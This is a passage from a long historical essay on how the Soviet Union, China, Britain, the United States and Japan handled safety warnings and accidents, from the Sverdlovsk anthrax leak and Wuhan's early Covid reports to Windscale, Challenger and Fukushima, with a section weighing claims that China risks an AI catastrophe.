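Soviet leaders had moved dangerous work away from a city before the Sverdlovsk leak. In 1937 a scientist at a military institute outside Moscow unknowingly infected himself with plague and carried it into the capital, where he and two other people died. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin then ordered the institute to move to an island in a lake. In both cases, leaders responded to an accident they could not ignore by reducing the number of people at risk from the next one, but the work continued.

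### Why illegality mattered

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* points out that the Soviet Union began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the convention. An honest accident report would therefore have revealed that the country was violating the treaty. Alibek told PBS Frontline that the treaty was one reason for the lie and fear of the public's reaction was another.

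Illegality does not fully explain the secrecy, because Soviet officials also hid accidents that broke no treaty, such as the 1957 waste explosion at Mayak and the 1960 missile disaster at Tyuratam. They acknowledged both in 1989, when Gorbachev's policy of openness made secrecy harder to defend. The story about Sverdlovsk outlasted that policy, for reasons recorded in the internal papers.

Hoffman (2010) published several of these papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and began describing the programme. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry circulated a draft proposing to tell the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the government's claims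 that it had never had biological weapons. A deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal the next day, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members complained that he had no right to disclose such information even to the 15 officials who received the draft.

That May the American and British ambassadors formally protested. The next day, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him a letter about the programme. Hoffman judges the letter so selective that officials were evidently lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. In the nuclear weapons programme, Sakharov could at least get an accurate estimate to Khrushchev. Because the biological programme was illegal, officials had a reason to keep even the country's leader poorly informed, so a scientist worried about safety had fewer people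 to approach.

### Foreign scientists and governments

American intelligence first heard of the accident from Soviet émigrés. Wampler and Blanton (2001) collected the declassified reports in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. In October 1979 the CIA considered the evidence insufficient, but by early 1980 it had found satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. Most intelligence agencies then thought it highly probable that the plant still had an active weapons programme. In its *Intelligence Assessment*, the U.S. State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence of current production.

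Meselson himself was among the doubters. When the CIA asked him to review its evidence, he noticed that much of it was second-hand. An American physicist living in Sverdlovsk at the time had seen nothing unusual. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. After meeting Soviet doctors, Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible" in 1988 and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it.

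Meselson was wrong about the source of the outbreak, which the intelligence agencies had identified correctly, but he was right that some of their details were unreliable. Early reports described an explosion and up to a thousand deaths, and analysts attributed the later deaths to infected meat. Like the nuclear experts in Vienna who accepted the Soviet account of Chernobyl, Meselson had judged a coherent story that Soviet officials would not let him check. He changed his mind when he could examine tissue, interview families and plot their answers on a map.

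In 1988 the newsletter that published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* called on the United States and the Soviet Union to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists. The convention did not provide for inspections. British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and the visits made them more suspicious.

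### Yeltsin's admission and the closed institutes

Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, told George Bush privately in February 1992 that an accident at a biological weapons plant had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said that nobody had asked him. He also said he had raised the matter with the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, who had Ustinov order the plant scrapped. According to Yeltsin, the work then moved elsewhere. He had an interest in blaming the army and the KGB, though his account of the move agrees with Alibek's.

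The military remained secretive despite his admission. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visits that were meant to include military sites. Alibek told PBS Frontline in the late 1990s that at least four Russian military facilities had never let visitors in, and Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the military institutes were still closed. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry again denied the leak. According to Wampler and Blanton, he claimed that nobody at the base had fallen ill, although the government's compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19.

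Yevstigneyev also appears in Alibek's account of a 1991 Soviet inspection of American laboratories. Alibek saw abandoned facilities and concluded that the United States no longer had a weapons programme. He says that Yevstigneyev threatened to dismiss his subordinates unless they found evidence of one. Alibek resigned soon after reporting what he had seen, and Yevstigneyev was promoted. Alibek is not neutral about his former colleagues, but if the story is true, it is one of the clearest cases of suppression in the Soviet record, because the threat came before the experts had written anything.

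### Would a democracy behave differently?

No accident in a democracy is directly comparable to Sverdlovsk. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* treats Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The United States also ran a large secret programme, but President Nixon ended it in 1969, before the convention existed, and most of the papers explaining his decision are now public.

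Officials running an illegal programme in a democracy would have at least as much reason to lie, since exposure could bring prosecution as well as disgrace. After Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin stocks, CIA employees kept a small quantity of shellfish poison. The secret came out within about five years, even though nobody had died, and a Senate committee questioned the agency's director about it at a public hearing in 1975.

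An accident that killed dozens of people in one district would probably be even harder to hide. The doctors in Sverdlovsk had seen the victims' lungs, and the families knew where their relatives had worked, but no newspaper could print their doubts until 1990. With a free press and independent courts, some of them would very likely have spoken publicly within weeks. These institutions help less when the harm is invisible. The people living near the Hanford plutonium plant had no cluster of sudden deaths to ask about, and they waited decades for the records of its radioactive releases.

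## Chinese mines, railways, hospitals and reactors

Most of the Soviet cases concern secret programmes whose files became public only after the state collapsed. China is also a one-party state, but it has a huge civilian economy, and its government publishes accident statistics, sets safety targets and sometimes releases detailed inquiry reports. It has hidden some hazards and corrected others, occasionally after a single accident.

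### Death ceilings and coal

By 2006 Chinese miners were digging 2.3 billion tonnes of coal a year. China Labour Bulletin's *Bone and Blood* describes a government that was "fully aware" of the human cost and had already introduced many new laws and policies. The Ministry of Coal Industry had once been responsible for both raising output and protecting miners. In 2001 a separate work safety agency took over enforcement, but local safety boards still did most of the inspecting, and the local officials above them won promotion by attracting investment and keeping growth high.

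In 2004 the central government began giving each province "death ceilings", limits on the number of accidental deaths in various categories. Exceeding a ceiling would hurt officials' chances of promotion. Each provincial government divided its quota among its cities. Some provinces added "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which safety regulators and other local officials could be promoted only if their area met its target. Guangdong adopted the first such rule in 2005, but 11 of the 31 provincial authorities still had none by mid-2014.

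In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, the economists Fisman and Wang (2017) compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceiling. In every category, reported totals clustered just below the ceiling, with few just above it. They took this as a sign that officials were manipulating the figures.

Real safety work is unlikely to produce such a pattern, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 400 deaths and its accidents are independent. If it expects exactly 400 deaths, chance alone will move the total by about 20 in a typical year, and the province will exceed its ceiling about half the time. To stay under the ceiling in 19 years out of 20, it would have to reduce the expected number to about 368. Accurate totals would then fall mostly between 330 and 400, so many reports of 395 to 400 would suggest that someone had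 stopped counting deaths. This clustering is strong evidence of manipulation but not proof, because officials could also produce some of it, and save lives, by closing dangerous mines each December as the total approached the limit.

Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives. They concluded that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. Some of the extra decline may reflect greater concealment, since city officials with more to lose also have more reason to hide deaths. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to expect inspectors to both improve safety and manipulate the measure.

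In an earlier study, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang compared workplace deaths at publicly traded Chinese firms with and without political connections from 2008 to 2013. They counted a firm as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. According to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, connected firms had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, against 0.024 at other firms. After adjusting for other differences, the rate at connected firms was still two to three times as high. The difference also appeared within individual firms as connected executives joined and left.

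The enforcement records suggest how this happened. No connected firm in the sample had a publicly reported major safety audit, compared with just under 5 per cent of similar unconnected firms. This protection seems to have ended once somebody died, since regulators reported violations at both kinds of firm at the same rate in years with fatal accidents. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the share prices of connected firms fell by as much as 9 per cent relative to those of unconnected firms, and connected executives tended to leave. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces with "no safety, no promotion" rules. Provinces did not adopt these rules at random, and Fisman and Wang call this result suggestive, but it is hard to explain if the targets only corrupted the statistics.

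### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011 one high-speed train ran into another near the eastern city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Railway Gazette summarises the official reconstruction. During a lightning storm a fuse failed in a signalling unit, which kept indicating a clear track when it should have switched to red. A technician noticed three faulty signals but missed the one that was falsely green. The dispatcher told the driver of train D3115 to proceed with caution. The faulty signals then brought the train to a stop, and the driver could not reach the dispatcher by radio. The control centre's display showed an empty line, so the dispatcher sent the next train, D301. D3115 stood for more than seven minutes, then moved off and reappeared on the display less than a minute before D301 hit it.

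The China Media Project reported that malfunctions and delays had already been mounting on China's new high-speed lines in mid-July, when the Ministry of Railways said that a new service naturally needed time to fix its problems.

After the crash, railway workers quickly buried the front carriage of D301 at the site. The ministry planned to brief only the state news agency and state television, but called a public press conference after other media protested. According to Chinascope, its spokesman, Wang Yongping, said the workers had buried the carriage to make the rescue easier, then added, "Whether you want to believe, is up to you." Propaganda officials told journalists not to report on the causes. Most Chinese media, including state-owned ones, ignored the order (Index on Censorship, *China social media response to Wenzhou crash challenges censorship*, 2011).

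Users of microblogs, which are services similar to Twitter, forced two further reversals. NDTV's *China bloggers evade censors to bare facts about train crash* reports that workers dug the carriage up again after an online outcry. Wenzhou officials also apologised and withdrew an order that barred local lawyers from taking victims' families as clients without permission, after bloggers exposed it.

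The State Council, China's cabinet, published its inquiry on 28 December, more than a month after the legal deadline. The inquiry held 54 officials responsible, and its 50-page report contained technical diagrams, names and penalties. It also criticised the ministry and the Shanghai railway bureau for failing to release information in time, according to Shanghai Daily's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*. Soviet inquiries into Chernobyl were less open about the officials in charge until the regulator reopened the case in 1990.

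The report was more cautious about who was most to blame. Caixin's *July 23 Train Crash Report Released* (2011) lists the report's three main culprits as the former railway minister Liu Zhijun, the ministry's deputy chief engineer Zhang Shuguang, and Ma Cheng, the head of the company that made the signals. Liu and Zhang had lost their posts in a corruption case months before the crash, and Ma had died in August, so blaming them did the government little harm. Readers quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* thought the government was still evading responsibility. The report also did not disclose whether inspectors had found similar faults on other lines.

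But the crash did lead to lower speeds, more safety checks and a review of construction plans, according to *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012). A lack of money had already begun to slow construction, so safety was only one reason for the more cautious pace. In the MIT master's thesis *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, Dong found that nobody in the ministry had analysed the hazards systematically, and recommended a professional safety authority at the highest level. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and separated the railway's regulator from its operator. The high-speed network has since grown to more than 45,000 kilometres without another accident on that scale.

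### Two doctors in Wuhan

SARS, a lethal respiratory disease, spread from southern China in 2002 while local leaders kept quiet about it. To prevent a repeat, the government started a national system in 2004 that let hospitals report infectious diseases to Beijing within hours. Officials in the capital watched the reports on screens, according to an NZ Herald article. In March 2019 Gao Fu, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

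In late December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. According to an official chronology printed in Xinmin Evening News (2020), Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist, told her hospital about three such patients on 27 December. The hospital informed the district disease control centre, and the city's centre investigated the same day. Two days later the hospital reported four more cases, all linked to a seafood market. At 15:10 on 30 December the city health commission sent hospitals an urgent internal notice, which someone posted online 12 minutes later.

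The political scientist Dali Yang recounts in *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020) that Gao saw the city's notices that evening while scanning group chats. They had been leaked against the rules, and the national system had not alerted him. He telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre, learned that the number of cases was well above the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, which sent experts to Wuhan the next day.

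Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) found that several laboratories also had evidence of a new SARS-like virus in December 2019, but that their results prompted no public warning. Echowall explains that China CDC could not issue one because the law left that decision to the National Health Commission. Local disease control centres answered in practice to local governments, which had their own reasons to delay a warning. Wuhan and Hubei leaders were holding their annual political meetings in January, and Wuhan went ahead with large public gatherings.

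On 31 December Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases. A later China CDC study counted 104 cases in December, with 15 deaths. Sixth Tone's *105 People Were Infected With COVID-19 by Dec. 31, Study Says* reports a larger gap for 20 January, the day officials acknowledged that the virus spread between people. Hubei had confirmed 270 cases by then, but more than 5,500 people it later confirmed as infected may already have been ill. Concealment explains only part of this difference, since doctors had no test for the virus at first and many patients had not yet gone to hospital.

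Unlike Zhang Jixian, the Wuhan eye doctor Li Wenliang shared his warning privately, telling a chat group of former classmates on 30 December that doctors had diagnosed seven cases of SARS linked to the market. His hospital's managers questioned him the next morning and made him write a statement. On 3 January police had him sign a reprimand for spreading false information. According to the Xinmin Evening News, the officer handling the matter also signed for an absent colleague. Li went back to work and caught the virus. On 4 February the Hubei authorities announced a merit award for Zhang, and Li died on 7 February.

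On this evidence, officials rewarded the doctor who used the approved route and punished the one who warned his peers, much as the channelling claim predicts. The approved route still failed, because the city and provincial officials who received Zhang's report kept it out of the national system that existed to receive it.

Li's death provoked such anger that the national anti-corruption agency investigated. *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate* (Cui, 2020) reports that in March the agency found the reprimand improper and told the police to withdraw it and apologise to Li's family. The police did so and disciplined two officers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) interprets the inquiry as an attempt to claim Li for the Communist Party and prevent him from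 becoming an opposition hero. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had already replaced the party chiefs of Hubei and Wuhan.

Legal reform took much longer. According to Yang's *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026), a draft law from October 2020 would have protected people who reported outbreaks lawfully, but the legislature did not pass the revised law until April 2025. Yang attributes much of the delay to the government's policy of eliminating the virus, which depended on celebrating success and left little room to examine the first weeks of the outbreak. The new law allows officials to impose the strictest controls before anyone has identified a disease. A second law, in force since November 2025, strengthens the duty to report an emergency. Both laws prohibit concealment and interference with reporting.

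Yang gives a "qualified yes" to the question in the paper's title. China should now do better in the middle and later stages of an outbreak, but the first uncertain days are still the hardest, because local officials may still be punished for passing on bad news.

### Reactors and the Taishan fuel damage

China's nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, belongs to the environment ministry, while state companies build and run the reactors. It is therefore more independent than the Soviet regulator was before 1984, although the ministry and the companies answer to the same party leadership. In January 2011 the State Council's research office warned that nuclear power was expanding too fast for the number of inspectors, and recommended a regulator that reported directly to the State Council. After the Fukushima accident that March, the government suspended approvals for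 new plants and inspected existing ones, but it left the regulator inside the ministry.

In December 2014 the regulator and two other agencies issued a policy statement on nuclear safety culture. They asked for leaders committed to safety, a learning organisation and a mechanism for questioning and reporting problems, all of which also appear in INSAG-4. They also said that the public has a right to information. IAEA experts reviewed the regulator in 2010 and returned in 2016. On the second visit they found that China had carried out most of the earlier recommendations, and they asked for more work on ageing plants and waste. Governments invite these teams and know when they are coming. The teams are better able to check rules and staffing than to find out whether a junior engineer dares to contradict a manager.

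A fault at the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong tested the promise of openness. The French state utility EDF owns 30 per cent of the plant, and its two reactors are of French design. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, an EDF subsidiary, had asked the American government for permission to use American technical help with a problem at unit 1. Framatome also accused the Chinese regulator of raising the permitted radiation limits outside the plant to keep it running. Two days after the report, the regulator announced that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings. It said no radioactivity had leaked into the environment and denied raising the limits. In July EDF said it would have shut down a reactor with this problem in France, and the Chinese operator stopped unit 1 on 30 July.

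A few leaking fuel rods are a common fault, and the operator, the regulator and the French partner all knew about these. The first three steps seem to have worked, though more slowly than EDF wanted. People living nearby learned of the damage about eight months after EDF first suspected it, and only because a foreign shareholder, which most Chinese reactors don't have, had written to a foreign government.

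### Approved routes upward

The oldest of these routes is the confidential internal reference report, which journalists at the state news agency still write. A leader who reads one can add a written instruction, which lower officials find hard to ignore. But the leader may do nothing, and the writer cannot then appeal by publishing the story.

Citizens can petition the government, and rules in force since May 2022 require offices to register and answer petitions and prohibit retaliation. But local governments have often intercepted petitioners on their way to Beijing, because complaints that reached the capital counted against them.

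Central authorities also send inspection teams, and work safety inspectors are supposed to arrive unannounced and go straight to the site. Outside teams can still miss what local officials do not show them. On 30 December 2019, a local team in Wuhan recorded that several members of one family had fallen ill. Yang argues in Good Authority that if national experts had seen that report, they would probably have recognised sooner that the virus was spreading between people.

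The government also pays for information. Under rules issued in 2018, a person who reports a major workplace hazard or violation can receive 15 per cent of the resulting fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan and a maximum of 300,000. Someone who exposes a concealed fatal accident can receive 30,000 to 60,000 yuan for each hidden death, up to the same maximum. These rewards work against the death ceilings by encouraging witnesses to report deaths that officials have a reason to hide. The Work Safety Law also forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems. In February 2026 the disease control administration added rewards for the first people and institutions to report major outbreaks.

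All these routes lead to the government, and none requires it to tell the public. They are most useful against a local manager or mayor whom the central government is willing to punish, and much less useful to an engineer warning about a project that the central government wants finished.

### Does this record predict an AI disaster?

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, argues that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". Drexel and Kelley, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cite an Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. They attribute the Chinese optimism to "disaster amnesia", which they say arises because censors remove accidents from public memory before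 anyone can demand reform.

They add that China's drive to lead the world in AI by 2030 resembles earlier rushed campaigns, and that a challenger usually accepts more risk than the country in front. They also argue that officials who fear for their careers hide early signs of trouble, which lets small accidents become large ones. Their examples include SARS, Covid and the 1990s blood trade that infected at least a million people with HIV. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections". CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel co-wrote, repeats the main claim.

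Drexel and Kelley anticipate two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They reply that many of its rules are meant to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that China's models are less advanced and therefore less dangerous. They reply that engineers can copy or steal advanced models and strip out the safety features.

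A more serious problem is that the paper cites about a dozen Chinese episodes, all of which went badly. A list of failures cannot show how often a country fails, and this one leaves out the Chinese reactors that have run for decades without a major accident. The paper mentions the Wenzhou train crash only as a scandal whose reforms had "limited impacts on public safety", which is hard to reconcile with the railway's later safety record. It also includes the Great Leap Forward and the one-child policy, which were political campaigns rather than accidents with a new technology. A fair test would also need to count disasters and near misses in democracies.

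The argument also combines two probabilities, the chance of an accident and the chance that the response fails to contain it, which multiply to give the chance of a catastrophe. Censorship and frightened officials mainly affect the chance that containment fails, and the Wuhan evidence strongly supports Drexel and Kelley on that point. Their case is weaker on the chance of an accident. A survey of the general public is weak evidence about the engineers who build AI systems, and Kelley concedes in the interview that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous. The mine studies would have been better evidence, because they show powerful firms avoiding inspection until somebody dies.

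Some of this has changed since 2023, though no emergency has yet tested the changes. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community discusses safety, and the 2025 public health laws give some people who report dangers the legal protection that Kelley found missing.

The successes that Drexel and Kelley omit were in mines and railways, where accidents are frequent and visible. The central government can count deaths, compare provinces and dismiss people, and railway passengers can post photographs. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan, officials there had a few ambiguous cases and a strong reason to wait for more. A dangerous fault in an AI system could look much more like those first cases than like a train crash.

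## Windscale, Challenger and Fukushima

Three accidents in democracies help show how much regime type explains: a fire in a British military reactor in 1957, the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant in 2011. Before each accident, someone inside the programme had given a warning that turned out to be right.

### The fire at Windscale

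The two Windscale reactors, called piles, stood on the coast of north-west England and made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bombs. In each, fans blew air through a block of graphite to cool the uranium inside, then up a tall chimney. In 1947 Terence Price, a newly recruited physicist, calculated what a fire would release. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price took his fears to managers at his laboratory, and its director, Sir John Cockcroft, eventually insisted on filters. The chimneys were already half built, so the filters went on top, and sceptics called them "Cockcroft's follies".

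A junior scientist in a secret weapons programme obtained an expensive change by going around the committee that rejected it. Soviet bomb scientists also got some of their requests approved through personal access to powerful people, so bypassing formal channels is not unique to authoritarian states.

Another warning had less effect. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape suddenly as heat. Eugene Wigner, the American physicist after whom this energy is named, expressed concern about it on a visit to Britain, as Batten (2011) recounts in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*. The designers had not allowed for it. Operators periodically heated the graphite to release the energy gradually, but the piles had too few instruments to do this properly. David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist, found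 that the written guidance for the person in charge was a memo of less than a hundred words.

The government also wanted tritium quickly for a hydrogen bomb. To produce it, the staff loaded Pile 1 with lithium-magnesium cartridges, which burn easily. By some accounts, technical staff warned about the new loads and their superiors dismissed the warnings.

The eighth release of Wigner energy began on 7 October 1957. The next day the operators heated the pile a second time, while parts of it were still getting hotter. At least one cartridge burst, and the cooling air fed a fire that the staff discovered on 10 October. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, put it out with water, which he knew might cause an explosion. The filters caught a significant part of the radioactivity, but enough iodine escaped for the authorities to ban the sale of local milk. The Times reported the ban on 14 October.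 Meanwhile, villagers near Mayak, where a waste tank had exploded less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, were leaving their homes without being told why.

### Macmillan and the Penney report

Sir William Penney chaired the inquiry. He had led the design of Britain's bombs, was waiting for Windscale's plutonium, and was a member of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant. The National Archives lists the other members as the deputy director of the Authority's main laboratory and two engineering professors, with the Authority's secretary taking the minutes. So the Authority largely investigated itself, as the Soviet nuclear ministry did after the Leningrad accident in 1975. But the committee interviewed 37 people and produced a frank report by 26 October. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, decided to keep the report secret, although he thought it had been prepared with "scrupulous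 honesty, even ruthlessness".

On 8 November 1957 Macmillan promised the House of Commons "the fullest possible information" and presented a less technical version of the inquiry report in a White Paper, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. When a member asked for an independent committee, he answered that all the real experts worked in one way or another under the Atomic Energy Authority. The Soviet Union had the same difficulty finding independent experts on its RBMK reactor.

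Macmillan was negotiating renewed nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared the report's criticisms could endanger the agreement, according to the editor of the journal that later printed it (Davies, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, 2017). Officials tried to get every copy back but shared information from the inquiry with an American team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. The same article, a Reuters dispatch, says Macmillan had the report rewritten after members of the Authority expressed concern about its findings. Nuclear Engineering International, however, says the Authority wanted to publish it in full. The members may have disagreed with each other.

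In May 1986, days after Chernobyl, a member of Parliament asked for the full Windscale report, and the minister referred him to the papers already published (Hansard, 1986). The government released the report in January 1988 under the rule that opened most official papers after 30 years. A minister then said that the released papers contained nothing on causes or effects that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). The minister had an interest in saying so, but Nuclear Engineering International also describes the White Paper as a faithful summary of the findings. Macmillan mainly withheld the detailed criticism of the Authority's organisation. The Soviet delegation in Vienna left out a physical fault in the control rods, which was a more dangerous omission.

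The White Paper resembled the Soviet account in one respect, because it partly blamed errors of judgement by unnamed operating staff. Newspapers looked for culprits, and at least one named a man who had been absent throughout. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's historian, later concluded that the accident had become inevitable and that the staff had acted with great courage. Ronald Gausden, who managed the piles, joined Britain's new nuclear inspectorate in 1960 and became its head in 1976, whereas Dyatlov, who supervised the Chernobyl test, was sent to a labour camp.

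### The O-ring memos

The shuttle took off with two booster rockets built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned past the inner ring of one joint, which engineers call blow-by (Michigan Public, *40 years after Challenger*, 2026). NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, kept flying while they studied the problem.

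In its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, found that NASA had listed the O-rings since December 1982 as a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding worse damage, the agency formally restricted further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The managers above Marshall who approved the launches did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

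On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reproduces the memo. Thiokol had a task force working on the joint, but neither its reports nor Boisjoly's memo went to the managers who approved launches.

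### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight and would be about 26°F at launch time. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly later compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, so the first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second. If it was late, hot gas could get past it, and by then the second ring might no longer touch the metal.

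The coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, had taken off with its O-rings at about 53°F. It also had the worst blow-by, with jet-black grease between the rings over almost a third of one joint's circumference. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Lund recommended that NASA not fly the shuttle below 53°F.

Someone on the line pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also suffered blow-by, at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't. The comparison that might have helped was missing, because the argument was about damaged flights only. The commission later included the undamaged ones and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

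(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. This exaggerates the evidence a little, since the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen with the results in view. But it is much stronger than the comparison of two flights that dominated the discussion, and nobody needed new data to make it.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but added that he would not launch against it. Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the commission that he may have used some of those words, and that he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights.

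Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes alone with their engineers and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Then Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present approved the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready. That night he and his colleagues found themselves trying, without success, to prove that the boosters would fail.

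Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if the boosters caused a delay, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. When a Marshall manager asked if anyone on the line disagreed, nobody answered. Brian Russell, one of the engineers, still regrets not speaking up. The launch director and three other top officials later testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

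### Twenty-three days

The commission began work a week after the accident, and NASA witnesses at first told it very little. At a public hearing on 6 February, a Marshall manager mentioned some concern about the cold and said that Thiokol had recommended launching. Four days later, in a closed session, Mulloy testified that everyone had agreed the temperature was no problem. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, stood up at the back of the room and told the commissioners that the company had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F.

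Most of this testimony was still secret when Boisjoly and another engineer, Bob Ebeling, described the teleconference to National Public Radio reporters, although Thiokol had ordered them not to talk. NPR broadcast their account on 20 February, 23 days after the accident. The commission then questioned the managers in public and published its report in June, with long extracts from their testimony. A House committee also investigated the accident and reviewed the commission's work.

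Thiokol demoted McDonald for speaking up. Members of Congress threatened to block the company from future NASA contracts if it punished him or the other engineers, and Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) says that McDonald's career was destroyed, but Michigan Public's account, based partly on interviews with him, is more detailed and probably more reliable.

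Boisjoly fared worse. A free press and an elected legislature protected his right to speak, but they could not stop colleagues from shunning him, and he left the company. He said NASA had tried to have him blackballed from the industry, and he spent the next 17 years as a forensic engineer and lecturer on ethics. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

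### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time the O-rings came back damaged and the shuttle survived, engineers and managers together widened their definition of acceptable damage, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. On her account, they mostly followed NASA's rules that night, and the division of work between offices kept information from their superiors.

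The commission's evidence supports much of this. NASA required each project to log anomalies and report them upward, but the booster project had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so managers above Marshall never saw reports of it. After the accident, Mulloy still insisted that the temperature dispute had been a matter for his level, because no launch rule covered the joint's temperature.

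Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan substituted culture for power in her explanation. Boisjoly and Thompson had not come to regard a cold launch as normal, and their superiors overruled them. Normalisation better explains the years before January 1986, when Boisjoly himself accepted flights within the range of past experience. Perrow's objection carries more weight for the evening before the launch, when NASA controlled Thiokol's contract and four Thiokol managers decided without their engineers. In the Soviet cases, officials also got used to a known fault over several years, but they could dismiss anyone who complained.

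### Falsified records at Fukushima

In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told Japan's nuclear regulator about a cracked steam dryer that he believed the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was concealing. Norimitsu Onishi and Ken Belson of The New York Times reported in 2011 that the regulator disclosed Sugaoka's identity to TEPCO, despite a new law protecting whistleblowers, and asked the company to inspect its own reactors.

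Two years passed before the regulator announced, in August 2002, that TEPCO might have falsified inspection records in 29 cases at three plants. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. Unlike Li Wenliang, whom the Wuhan police reprimanded for bypassing official channels, Sugaoka had used them, but the office that received his report revealed his identity.

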